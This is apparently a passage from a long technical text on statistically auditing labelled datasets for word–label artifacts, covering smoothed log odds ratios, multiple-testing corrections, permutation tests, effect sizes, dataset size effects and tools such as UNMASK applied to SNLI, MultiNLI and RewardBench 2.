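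The rare word and the common word have the same log odds ratio, and the prior shrinks both by the same amount. Only dividing by the standard error separates them, because the rare word's estimate is ten times as uncertain. The prior mainly affects the order of the other words. It lowers z by 29% for the slightly skewed function word but by only 17% for the two strongly skewed words.

A flat prior instead adds the same number to every word's counts. Adding 100 to each count turns 9 and 1 into 109 and 101, and the rare word's log odds ratio falls from 2.20 to 0.08. The common word's counts become 1,000 and 200, and its log odds ratio falls only to 1.61. This is the same kind of shrinkage as in Gururangan and colleagues' smoothed PMI, and it demotes rare words even if the score doesn't use a standard error.

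In the Senate speeches on abortion, dividing by the standard error moved words about babies and women up the rankings, which fit how each party framed the issue, but some function words remained near the top. With the frequency-based prior, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal" replaced them. Monroe and colleagues prefer using this prior to removing stop words, because a stop list would also delete "her", which is clearly relevant to the debate.

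The method needs care with words that almost never occur under one of the labels. With only 0.5 added to each cell, "nobody is" has a log odds ratio of 8.9 and a standard error of 1.41, so it scores about 6, while "man is" scores 14. "Nobody is" would rank last of the four bigrams even though it predicts its label most reliably, because the odds ratio of a bigram with no exceptions can't be estimated precisely. With a frequency-based prior a tenth the size of the dataset, "nobody is" scores 38 and the four bigrams are in the same order as under the ordinary z-statistic. An auditor who uses this method on labelled data should therefore choose a substantial prior, count each text only once per word, and remember that the score measures the amount of evidence as well as the strength of the association.

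### What to report

No single number can replace the others, so an audit should report four things for each word and label: the number of texts with the word, the label's share among them next to its overall share, a measure of strength with its interval, and a p-value corrected for the number of tests. The odds ratio is a good default for strength because its interval is easy to calculate. The table below reports these for three examples from SNLI, two real and one invented. It uses the simplest correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here 84,000.

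| | Texts | Share contradiction (33% overall) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 369 (214 to 636) | below 10^−1000 |
| "man is" | 56,721 | 36% | 1.14 (1.12 to 1.16) | below 10^−20 |
| Invented rare word | 12 | 75% | 6.0 (1.6 to 22) | 1 |

Ranking by p-value alone would put "man is" far above the rare word, while ranking by odds ratio alone would reverse the order. With all four columns, a reader can see that "man is" is certainly but weakly associated with its label, and that the rare word may be a strong clue or almost no clue.

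Published audits usually report some of these numbers. Fang and colleagues plotted each word's count against its label share and marked the words that passed a corrected test. Of 3,852 words, 83 passed, and they judged these a minor problem because none was frequent, a conclusion that p-values alone could not have supported. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models' answers, calculates a smoothed log odds ratio for each word and reports only words that remain significant after correction.

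Filtering words by significance and then sorting them by strength is sensible, but it tends to exaggerate the strength of the top entries. Among thousands of words, chance is more likely to have raised the highest estimates than lowered them. The auditor should therefore recalculate the share and the odds ratio on texts not used for the ranking, as Schuster and colleagues did with the shares of FEVER's bigrams.

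## Correcting for tests on thousands of words

If none of the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary were associated with the labels, testing each word once at a significance level of 0.01 could still flag about 280 of them, because an unrelated word has a 1% chance of being flagged. Testing each word against all three labels could produce about 840 flags. The real numbers would be lower, since a word that occurs in fewer than five texts can't reach 0.01 when p0 is 1/3, but the tests would still flag many words by chance.

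### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues divided 0.01 by 28,000, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 2.8 million, or a one-sided z of 4.96. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. If each of 28,000 words unrelated to the label has a 1 in 2.8 million chance of passing, the probability of any false finding, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 0.01.

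The argument holds even if the tests aren't independent, but it requires each p-value to be correct. If repeated words or prolific annotators make the p-values too small, dividing the threshold doesn't fix them.

With three labels, there are 84,000 tests, so dividing by 28,000 keeps the family-wise error rate below 3%, not 1%. Dividing by 84,000 raises the required z to about 5.2. The table shows what share of a word's texts must have the same label for the word to pass the z-test.

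| Texts with the word | One test at 0.01 | 28,000 tests | 84,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.3% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 10,000 | 34.4% | 35.7% | 35.8% |

Correcting for 28,000 tests instead of one means that detecting the same share takes about four and a half times as many texts. Tripling the number of tests to cover all three labels requires only 9% more texts, so there is little reason not to count them all.

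Gardner and colleagues plotted each word's frequency against its label share and drew a curve showing the share required for significance at each frequency. Very many words fell above the curve. A PMI cutoff would be a horizontal line and would miss many of these words, because the curve falls as words become more common. For entailment, "there" had the highest z and "near" the fifth highest.

At the other end of the plot, the correction rules out rare words. Even a word whose texts all have the same label must appear in at least 14 texts to pass an exact test, or 15 if the divisor is 84,000.

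An auditor can make the correction milder by leaving out words that are too rare to pass, since these can't cause false findings. If 8,000 words occurred in at least 14 texts, the threshold for one label would be 0.01/8,000, or 1 in 800,000. Leaving out rare words is legitimate because the number of texts containing a word doesn't depend on how those texts are labelled.

### Can a minimum count replace the correction?

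Fang and colleagues applied the same correction to CKBP v2, their set of about 5,000 everyday statements. With 3,852 words, the threshold was about 1 in 385,000, and 83 words passed. Without a correction, each label could have produced up to 39 false findings. They also ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

The minimum count of 20 reduces the number of tests, but the remaining tests still need correction. About 22% of the statements are plausible. If an unrelated word occurs in 20 statements, the probability that ten or more of them are plausible is 0.5%, and ten would be enough for significance at 0.01 without correction. Among a thousand unrelated words with this count, about five would be false findings.

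A minimum of 20 occurrences also suits neither label, because a word needs at least nine to pass an exact test for the plausible label and at least 53 for the implausible one. Calculating the minimum from the significance threshold and the label's share of the data is better than choosing a round number.

CKBP v2 has less than a hundredth as many examples as SNLI, and most of its words are too rare for a moderate association to be significant after the correction. Its short list of flagged words is therefore not evidence that it is cleaner than SNLI.

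### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, which is often stricter than an audit needs. A list of 500 words with ten false findings is still useful to someone looking for flaws in a dataset. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. This share is defined as zero when there are no findings.

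Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate a limit for each rank by multiplying the rank by the chosen rate and dividing by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit.
4. Keep that finding and all those ranked above it.

For example, with ten tests and a rate of 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 with each rank:

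| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.040 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure keeps eight findings. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and keeps three. The procedure also counts a p-value above its own limit as a finding if a larger one is within its limit. For instance, if the fifth p-value were 0.027, it would exceed its limit of 0.025, but the procedure would still keep all eight findings.

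The limits come from estimating the share of findings that are false. If all ten null hypotheses were true, a cutoff of 0.0344 would produce 10 × 0.0344 = 0.344 false findings on average. Eight p-values meet that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.344/8, or 4.3%. Raising the cutoff to 0.0459 gives 0.459/9, or 5.1%, which is too high.

These ten p-values are the smallest of 15 that Benjamini and Hochberg took from a trial of two heart attack treatments. With all 15 in the list, the limits are lower and the procedure finds only four significant results. Leaving out the five largest p-values doubles that number, so an auditor must not drop words after seeing their p-values. Dropping rare words is safe if the choice depends only on their counts.

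A simulation in *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, a set of university course notes, compares the methods. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 produced 139 findings, of which 49 were false. The Bonferroni correction produced 27, none of them false. A cutoff chosen to keep the false share of findings below 5% produced 75, of which three were false.

The advantage grows with the number of real effects, because each real finding raises the p-value cutoff for the next one. Interest in the false discovery rate grew with devices that measure thousands of genes at once. *Large-scale Hypothesis Testing and FDRs*, a textbook chapter, describes looking for a few interesting genes among many irrelevant ones, but SNLI has far more than a few real associations. If 4,200 of the 84,000 tests passed at a false discovery rate of 1%, the cutoff would be 0.0005 (a z of 3.3), and about 42 of the findings might be false.

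Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening, where people will examine the findings further and too many false leads would waste their time. The method therefore suits an audit that ends with someone reading a list of words. Bonferroni is the better choice if each flagged word leads directly to an action, such as deleting examples.

The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to every part of it. Suppose a list of 1,000 words has a false discovery rate of 5%, so about 50 are false. These will mostly be near the bottom of the list, with p-values just within the limit. If the auditor reports only the 100 weakest findings, a large share of them could be false.

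### Words that occur together

Words in a dataset do not occur independently. If "peanut" and "butter" nearly always occur together, the tests for the two words use almost the same texts and give almost the same result. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but still counts them as two separate tests, so it is stricter than necessary.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Later work extended it to tests that tend to err in the same direction, such as those on "peanut" and "butter". However, the three tests on one word tend to err in opposite directions, because a surplus of one label means a shortage of the others. A version of the procedure that is valid for any kind of dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to the number of tests. For 84,000 tests the sum is about 12, which is a large correction for what is probably a small problem. Dependence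 also makes false findings cluster, so one audit may have none and another may have many, even if the average across audits is right.

A permutation test can account for these relationships directly. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) describes the standard method, due to Westfall and Young. Applied to words, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts, leaving the texts themselves unchanged.
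2. Test every word again and record only the largest test statistic, or the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 999.
4. For each word in the real data, count the shuffles whose recorded value is at least as extreme as the word's own. Add one and divide by 1,000 to get the corrected p-value.

Shuffling the labels leaves the texts intact, so "peanut" and "butter" still occur together in every shuffle, and the recorded values account for this overlap. If an audit includes rare words, recording the smallest exact p-value is better than recording the largest z, because z overstates the evidence for rare words and a few of them could set the cutoff for all the others. In SNLI, the auditor can shuffle the three labels among each caption's hypotheses, so that each caption keeps one hypothesis per label.

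About a thousand shuffles are enough, whereas a separate permutation test for each word would take millions. The recorded value already includes the correction, so the auditor can compare the result with 0.01. Each shuffle still requires testing the whole vocabulary, for a total of 84 million tests on SNLI.

The permutation method usually provides only a modest gain for single words. Even if the 28,000 words behaved like 14,000 independent ones, the required z would fall from 4.96 to 4.82, and a word would need about 5% fewer texts to pass. The method is more useful for phrases and other overlapping patterns, where hundreds of candidates may match nearly the same texts.

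### Why the strongest words look too strong

Correcting the p-values limits false findings but doesn't correct the estimated strength of real associations. Suppose 1,000 words each occur in 100 SNLI hypotheses and each has a true contradiction share of 50%. To pass the z-test at the threshold for 28,000 tests, at least 57 of a word's 100 hypotheses must be labeled contradiction. About 97 of the 1,000 words will reach that number by luck. Their average observed share will be 59%, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.9 instead of the true 2.0.

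A stricter threshold makes this exaggeration worse, because chance must then inflate a word's measured association more for the word to pass. Benjamini and Hochberg mention the same problem in medicine, where researchers who overlooked the number of comparisons tended to report exaggerated differences between treatments.

To fix this, the auditor can find the words in one half of the data and measure them in the other. In the discovery half, the auditor tests all words and selects those that pass. In the confirmation half, the auditor tests only the selected words and recalculates their shares, odds ratios and intervals. The 97 words above would then have an average share of about 50%, their true value. The confirmation test also needs a much milder correction. For 100 selected words, the threshold is 0.01/100, or a z of 3.7.

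Splitting the data in half makes z about 30% smaller. A word with a z of 6 in the full dataset will have a z of about 4.2 in each half and will usually fail the test in the discovery half. One corrected test on all the data is more sensitive if the only goal is to find out whether an association exists. If the goal is to rank words by strength or report odds ratios, the split is worth the lost sensitivity.

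The two halves must also be separate. If both contain hypotheses by the same annotator, the test on the second half will confirm associations that come from that person's habits. The auditor should therefore put all of each annotator's texts in the same half, and keep all texts that share a premise or prompt together. Even then, an artifact that comes from the instructions to all workers will appear in both halves.

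### UNMASK's protocol

Ravuru and Srivastava combine most of these steps in UNMASK. Their software tests patterns that a language model proposes instead of every word in the vocabulary. For MultiNLI, they used 5,000 training examples with equal numbers of each label, and the search went as follows:

1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o read the examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and suggested up to five surface patterns per batch. Each came with a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern, for instance, was that the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. This produced 625 candidates.
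2. **Cleaning the list.** The software removed near-duplicates, a second language model checked the code, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. A further pass merged patterns that had similar descriptions and matched mostly the same examples. This left 172.
3. **Discovery.** On 70% of the examples, the software ran Fisher's test for every pattern and label and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05. A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and at least five matching examples.
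4. **Replication.** The association had to be significant again in the other 30%, again with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
5. **Selection.** The software discarded patterns that matched more than 90% of the examples with the label, as probably part of the label's definition, and patterns whose matches had the label less than 35% of the time. It scored the rest on the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples they matched, and the share of their matches that had the label. It then grouped patterns that occurred together, took the best of each group and kept the top ten.

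GPT-4o had no access to the labels, so it could not choose patterns that happened to fit them in this sample, and the p-values remain valid. However, its training data may have included published accounts of MultiNLI's artifacts, which would make the rediscovery of negation less impressive. The correction is also mild because there are only 516 candidates to test, instead of tens of thousands.

The disadvantage is that the software can't find a pattern that hasn't been proposed. On CivilComments, the ten selected patterns included words for six of the eight identity groups that the dataset tracks, but not "male" or "female". When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the MultiNLI search with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, a third model classified eight of the top ten patterns as the same.

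Replication doesn't guarantee a precise estimate either. The top-ranked MultiNLI pattern combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and its odds ratio for contradiction is 10. The reported shares imply that it matched only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions. With so few matches, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 87. A minimum odds ratio of 1.5 should therefore apply to the lower end of the interval.

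### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses and serve as a guide in its training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, each prompt has one "chosen" response and three "rejected" ones. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers. The labels are "chosen" and "rejected", and these are the results:

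| Subset | Prompts | Significant patterns | Example | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 163 | More than 300 words: rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information: chosen | 161 |
| Math | 183 | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step": chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 3 | Section headers: chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses: chosen | 3.6 |
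| Precise instruction following | 160 | 0 | None | – |

The odds ratio of 161 is a rough estimate. Every matching response was a chosen one, so the unadjusted ratio in the sample is infinite, and the reported value must come from an adjustment for the empty cell. If 22 of about 540 held-out responses matched, adding 0.5 to each cell would give 161, with an interval from about 10 to 2,700.

Malik and colleagues deliberately built this association into the Safety subset by combining one refusal with three compliant responses, so the label measures refusal. UNMASK's 90% filter did not catch the association because each refusal pattern covers only some of the refusals. The finding still matters to users of the benchmark because a reward model that always scores apologies highest would do well on this subset without judging whether the request was harmful.

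The Focus results look more like artifacts. The chosen responses answer the original prompts, while the rejected ones answer slightly altered versions. Length and bullet points aren't necessarily related to staying on topic, so the differences probably come from how the responses were produced.

In Ties, a single question about Hogwarts could explain the house names. Ravuru and Srivastava describe splitting the data by rows, with equal label shares, and do not mention keeping responses to the same prompt together. If one question's answers are in both parts, the pattern will replicate, but that won't show that it holds for other questions.

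In the subset on precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the subset may have no surface patterns, or only ones that their code can't express. The sample may also be too small. Its 160 prompts have 640 responses, of which about 450 would be in the discovery part. If no other pattern was significant, a pattern that matched a tenth of those would pass only if roughly half of its matches were chosen responses, compared with 25% overall. That is an odds ratio above 3, higher than the 2.8 for section headers in the Factuality subset.

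Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Math subset is only slightly larger and four patterns passed there, one with an odds ratio of 2.2. The way the smaller subset was built also makes simple patterns less likely. Its instructions vary from prompt to prompt (one is to answer without the letter "u"), and a program checked which responses obeyed them, so a surface feature can be right for one prompt and irrelevant to the next.

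## How dataset size changes the findings

In the RewardBench 2 subset on precise instructions, a typical pattern needed an odds ratio above 3 to pass the test. In SNLI, a common word can pass with an odds ratio of 1.1, mostly because SNLI has more texts. An auditor who ignores dataset size will overrate weak associations in large datasets and miss strong ones in small datasets.

### The smallest share that counts as significant

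Setting z to the chosen threshold in the formula for the z-statistic and solving for the label share gives the smallest share that counts as significant:

smallest significant share = p0 + z√(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The table uses SNLI's p0 of 1/3 and the corrected threshold of z = 4.96.

| Texts with the word | Smallest significant share | Odds ratio at that share | Cohen's w at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
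| 100 | 56.7% | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 35.7% | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 34.1% | 1.03 | 0.016 |

When a word occurs in 100 times as many texts, the gap between its label share and chance can be a tenth as large and still pass the test. With 100 texts, a word passes only if its association is large by the usual convention for Cohen's w. If the word occurs in 100,000 texts, a share less than one percentage point above chance can be enough, even though a classifier that guessed the label from that word would be wrong about two times in three.

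By the same formula, a gap of 10 percentage points becomes significant at about 550 texts, a gap of 5 points at about 2,200, and a gap of 1 point at about 55,000.

### A model of biased collection

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people write examples to argue that larger datasets will show more of these associations. In the model, there are two labels, and a writer thinks of examples from a pool in which a word such as "amazing" is unrelated to the label. If an example contains "amazing" but is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. They claim only that the result resembles the biases in existing datasets, not that people work this way.

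Out of 200 examples with "amazing", 100 are positive and 100 negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the positive share is

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The replacements go through the same process, so they don't change this share. It is 50% if r = 0, 52.6% if r = 0.1, and 100% if r = 1. With three labels, if the writer discards both wrong labels at the same rate, the share is 1/(3 − 2r). For "nobody" in SNLI, the observed share of 99.5% implies that r is about 0.997.

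The observed share varies around its expected value by chance. Its variance follows from the binomial formula p(1 − p)/n with p = 1/(2 − r):

variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)²n)

The paper squares the whole fraction in front of 1/n. This must be a mistake, because for r = 0 it would give a variance of 1/(16n) instead of the correct 1/(4n). The argument still holds, because with either formula the variance shrinks as n grows while the expected share stays the same. More data from the same process therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

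With two labels, the expected z-statistic for a word that occurs n times is r√n/(2 − r). It reaches the significance threshold of 4.96 at about 220 occurrences if r = 0.5, 8,900 if r = 0.1, and 970,000 if r = 0.01. Any r above zero will produce a significant result given enough occurrences. A larger dataset also has a larger vocabulary and so needs a stricter correction, but this has little effect. Ten times as many distinct words raises the threshold only to about 5.4, while ten times as many texts more than triples the expected z.

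The result can change if new writers add examples to the dataset. Gardner and colleagues point out that different writers' habits may cancel out, which would move the label share back towards p0. Habits that most writers share, such as those that come from the instructions or from how common a word is, will remain.

### A quarter of SNLI

Gardner and colleagues repeated their SNLI analysis on a random 24% of the training data, as a control for a filtered set of the same size. Far fewer words were above the significance curve in this sample than in the full dataset.

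A random 24% sample contains about 24% of each word's texts, so the formula predicts that z falls to about √0.24, or 49%, of its original value. A word with 10,000 texts and a contradiction share of 37% has a z of 7.8 in the full data. In the sample, it would have about 2,400 texts and the same share, so its z would be about 3.8, which is not significant.

Gardner and colleagues say larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. This fits their definition, under which a word has an artifact if its share differs significantly from an even split. If an artifact is an association that comes from how people made the data, the sample has essentially the same artifacts as the full dataset but provides less evidence of them. The number of flagged words is therefore a poor measure of how biased a dataset is unless we know the dataset's size.

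### Ten significant words

All ten words that Nguyen tested, the five most common subjects and five most common main verbs of SNLI hypotheses, had highly significant associations with the labels. Their effect sizes, calculated from the published label shares, range from very small to nearly large:

| Word | Label with the largest excess | p-value | Cohen's w |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sitting" | Contradiction, 54.5% | rounded to 0 | 0.48 |
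| "people" | Entailment, 41.9% | rounded to 0 | 0.18 |
| "are" | Entailment, 39.2% | 10^−132 | 0.14 |
| "women" | Contradiction, 38.4% | 4 × 10^−80 | 0.11 |
| "wearing" | Entailment, 37.8% | 2 × 10^−36 | 0.10 |
| "is" | Neutral, 35.9% | 7 × 10^−81 | 0.09 |
| "boy" | Contradiction, 35.8% | 2 × 10^−14 | 0.08 |
| "men" | Contradiction, 36.5% | 5 × 10^−14 | 0.08 |
| "playing" | Entailment, 34.9% | 10^−17 | 0.06 |
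| "man" | Contradiction, 35.1% | 6 × 10^−9 | 0.04 |

Only "sitting" comes close to a large effect by the usual convention, and half of the words fall short of even a small one.

"Is" and "boy" have almost the same effect size, w, but the p-value for "is" is smaller by a factor of more than 10^66 because "is" is more common. With three labels, the p-value equals e^(−X²/2), where X² = nw² and n is the number of hypotheses containing the word. The published figures therefore imply that n is about 51,000 for "is" and 9,100 for "boy". Nguyen made significant results almost inevitable by choosing the most common words. In a dataset a tenth the size of SNLI with the same label shares, the p-value for "man" would be about 0.15, but the p-value for "sitting" would still be below 10^−30.

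### Do significance tests suit language data?

Corpus linguists had already argued about whether to use significance tests on large collections of text. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that the null hypothesis is never true of language because people don't choose words at random. To show why size matters, Kilgarriff gives the example of shoppers buying cat food and shoe polish on the same trip. The two purchases have no obvious connection, but both may depend slightly on the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income. A thousand shopping trips would not reveal such a link, but a billion probably would. A test can show that a relation isn't random, but linguists want to know whether there is a good reason for it.

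Kilgarriff supports this with an experiment on 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, divided at random into two halves so that there was no systematic difference between them. If word occurrences were independent, each word's average contribution to the chi-squared statistic would be 0.5. It was 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group. The test failed because words cluster within texts, as they did in a similar experiment by Lijffijt and colleagues. They argue that this discredits the assumption that words occur independently, but not statistical testing itself.

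Kilgarriff's other evidence is more relevant to dataset size. A 1982 comparison of British and American English found significant differences for virtually all common words. In a study of which grammatical patterns verbs take, a simple cutoff on relative frequency worked better than two significance tests, though it missed rare patterns.

The makers of a labelled dataset can make the null hypothesis true by design, so the claim that it is never true goes too far. SNLI, for example, balances its premises across labels, which keeps premise words unrelated to the label at any dataset size, apart from the effect of a few missing pairs.

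Gries replied in the same journal and, according to Lijffijt and colleagues, recommended effect sizes, confidence intervals and exploratory analysis as remedies. In a later mailing-list message, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* (2010), Gries added that p-values corrected for multiple tests sometimes work exactly as intended. Effect sizes answer Kilgarriff's objection because they don't grow with the dataset. Correcting p-values isn't enough on its own, since a trivial association can still pass the stricter threshold in a dataset with a few times as many texts.

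Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, agrees with Kilgarriff about sample size but rejects the argument based on non-random word choice. A test requires researchers to draw texts at random from a definable population, not people to choose words at random, and Koplenig argues that no corpus meets this condition. In an invented example, 300 sentences, 90% from writing and 10% from speech, show a clear association between two features. When Koplenig varied the mix from all writing to all speech, the association was not significant in about 53% of the mixes. The mix of sources can also affect whether an association is significant in a labelled dataset that combines several forums or genres.

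Koplenig illustrates the effect of size by saying that a difference between 50.05% and 50.00% is highly significant with about 600,000 observations. The first figure should probably be 50.5%, since a difference of 0.05 percentage points would take about 60 million observations.

As a replacement, Koplenig's *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (2019) proposes permutation tests, which don't assume random sampling. It compares the complete works of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare in 250-word pages. Shakespeare uses about one more distinct word per page on average, a difference Koplenig calls "substantial". Only 3 of 100,000 random reshuffles of the pages produced a difference that large. But one word per page is a small difference, and it is significant because there are almost 6,800 pages, so permutation tests can also make small differences significant when samples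 are large.

Kilgarriff is right that statistical significance is a poor guide to importance in a large dataset. But corrected p-values are still useful in an audit alongside effect sizes, as Gries argues, especially for rare words, which can appear mostly under one label by chance.

Koplenig's objection means that an auditor has to say what a p-value refers to. Describing what a model could learn from SNLI's training pairs requires no test, because the share of pairs with "nobody" that are contradictions, 99.5%, can be counted directly. A test becomes relevant when the auditor wants to know whether the pattern would recur in new data from the same process. SNLI is better suited to such a test than most corpora. Koplenig accepts significance tests for experiments with random assignment, and SNLI resembles an experiment in that its makers set the labels and had workers write a hypothesis for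 each. Online comments that people label after they are written lack this design.

### Deciding what is large enough to matter

The auditor should choose the smallest effect that matters before looking at the results, and give a reason for the choice. In the 2010 message, Gries asked someone who counted only differences of at least a factor of two what made that rule better than the usual cutoff for p-values. One possible reason is the accuracy a classifier could gain. If a word's label share is 5 percentage points above p0, guessing that label gains 5 points of accuracy on the texts with the word, and much less on the whole dataset. The limit should be lower for words that must not predict the label at all, such as neutral identity words in toxicity data. A classifier can also combine many weak clues, so a limit for single words doesn't replace a hypothesis-only model.

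The table compares an interval for each word's share with a limit of 5 points on either side of p0, or 28.3% to 38.3%. It covers three SNLI bigrams that Román Jaimes counted and an invented rare word. The intervals use the same strict threshold as the tests, z = 4.96, with an exact method for the rare word, and treat each occurrence as a separate, independent text.

| | Occurrences | Share contradiction | Interval | Conclusion |
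|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 83% to 89% | Large enough to matter |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 41% to 43% | Large enough to matter |
| "man is" | 56,721 | 36% | 35% to 37% | Too small to matter |
| Invented rare word | 12 | 75% | 11% to 99.9% | Undecided |

The interval for "man is" shows that the association is too small to matter by this standard, even though its z is 13. The rare word's interval includes both no association and a very strong one.

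An auditor who concludes that an association is too small to matter because its whole interval lies within the limits is using a form of equivalence test. Such a test starts by assuming that the association is at least as large as the limit, rather than absent as in an ordinary test, and rejecting that assumption takes data. Even if a word's observed share is exactly 1/3, the interval fits within 5 points on either side only if the word occurs in at least about 2,200 texts. Most words are rarer than that and will remain undecided. With a 5% significance level and no correction for multiple tests, about 240 texts are enough, but the auditor will then wrongly clear some words.

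The intervals also have to allow for texts that are not independent. Gries (2022) gives an example in *Toward more careful corpus statistics*, using a million-word corpus of British English in which "give" occurs 444 times and "given" 365 times. Standard 95% intervals, which treat all words as independent, run from 405 to 487 for "give" and from 329 to 404 for "given", so they do not quite overlap. Intervals based on resampling whole texts overlap substantially.

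### What a small dataset could have detected

If an audit of a small dataset flags few words, it should report which associations it could have detected. The probability that a test detects an association of a given size is called its power. For a true label share p1, the number of texts needed for 80% power is approximately

n = [ (z√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

With p0 = 1/3 and z = 4.96, a word with a true share of 50% needs about 270 texts, one with 43.3% needs about 760, and one with 38.3% needs about 3,000. These numbers are higher than those from the threshold formula because a word whose true share equals the threshold passes only about half the time.

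In SNLI, 270 texts are 0.05% of the training pairs. In a dataset of 3,000 examples, they are 9%, and few words other than function words are that common. A word that occurs in 1% of the hypotheses would appear in about 5,500 SNLI texts and would pass the test if 36.5% of them had the same label. In the smaller dataset, it would appear in 30 texts, and 24 of them (80%) would need to have the same label. The smaller vocabulary allows a somewhat milder correction, but the required share would still be higher than in SNLI.

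### Comparing datasets at equal size

Comparing two datasets by their flagged words is fair only if the datasets are the same size. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared three ways of collecting NLI data. In one, crowd workers wrote hypotheses, as they did for MultiNLI. In the other two, software paired existing or machine-translated sentences, and workers only labelled the pairs. Labelling is cheaper, so the same budget bought about 3,000 written examples or more than 6,000 labelled ones. Before calculating the PMI between words and labels, the researchers reduced the larger sets to about 3,000 examples and took a sample of the same size from MultiNLI.

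In the written sets and the MultiNLI sample, the words most associated with contradiction were "never", "no", "not" and "any", with PMI values between 0.88 and 1.18. In the automatically paired sets, the top words included "points", "census" and "brought", with values between 0.39 and 0.88. Vania and colleagues conclude that automatic pairing is less prone to this artifact, but they suspect this is a side effect of another artifact, since paired sentences often share many words.

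Datasets of equal size can still differ in label shares and sentence length. In the two sets built by pairing similar sentences, about 40% of the training examples are contradictions, compared with a third in the written sets. This lowers the highest possible PMI for that label by roughly 15%. The paired news sentences are also about twice as long as the written ones, so a typical word occurs in more of them. Where label shares differ, the auditor can also sample the same number of examples for each label.

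*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compares five ways of having workers write hypotheses, using 8,500 training examples for each and MultiNLI samples of the same size. Giving workers an existing sentence to start from largely removed the association between negation and contradiction, and no strong new associations appeared. A word that occurs in 1% of these hypotheses has 85 texts, and about 59% of them would need to have the same label for the association to be significant at a z of 4.96. A comparison of this size can therefore rule out strong new associations, but not moderate ones.

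If one dataset is much larger than the other, the auditor can draw many random samples from it, each the size of the smaller dataset, and average the number of flagged words across the samples. Each sample should keep all the hypotheses for a premise together to preserve the dataset's balance of labels.

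## Checking whether a trained model uses the flagged words

A classifier trained on SNLI could learn to associate "nobody" with contradiction, but it could also learn to compare the two sentences, which predicts the label better. The flagged words show only which shortcuts are available in the data. Whether a model uses them also depends on what it learned in pretraining and on whether the rest of the input is enough to predict the label.

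In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained two copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on SNLI. The copy that saw only hypotheses scored 70%, and the one that saw both sentences scored 91%. They then rewrote the premises of 300 test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". She is in a green field in the original premise and on an ox in the Sahara in the new one.

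A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get every edited pair wrong. The full model got about 73% right, so it was using the premises. A bag-of-words model that was also given both sentences got 16%. But the full model got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment, compared with 76% to 90% for the other five changes. This may be because it relies partly on artifacts, or because those edits are harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign of reliance on artifacts but not proof of it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the experiment to more tasks and finds that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

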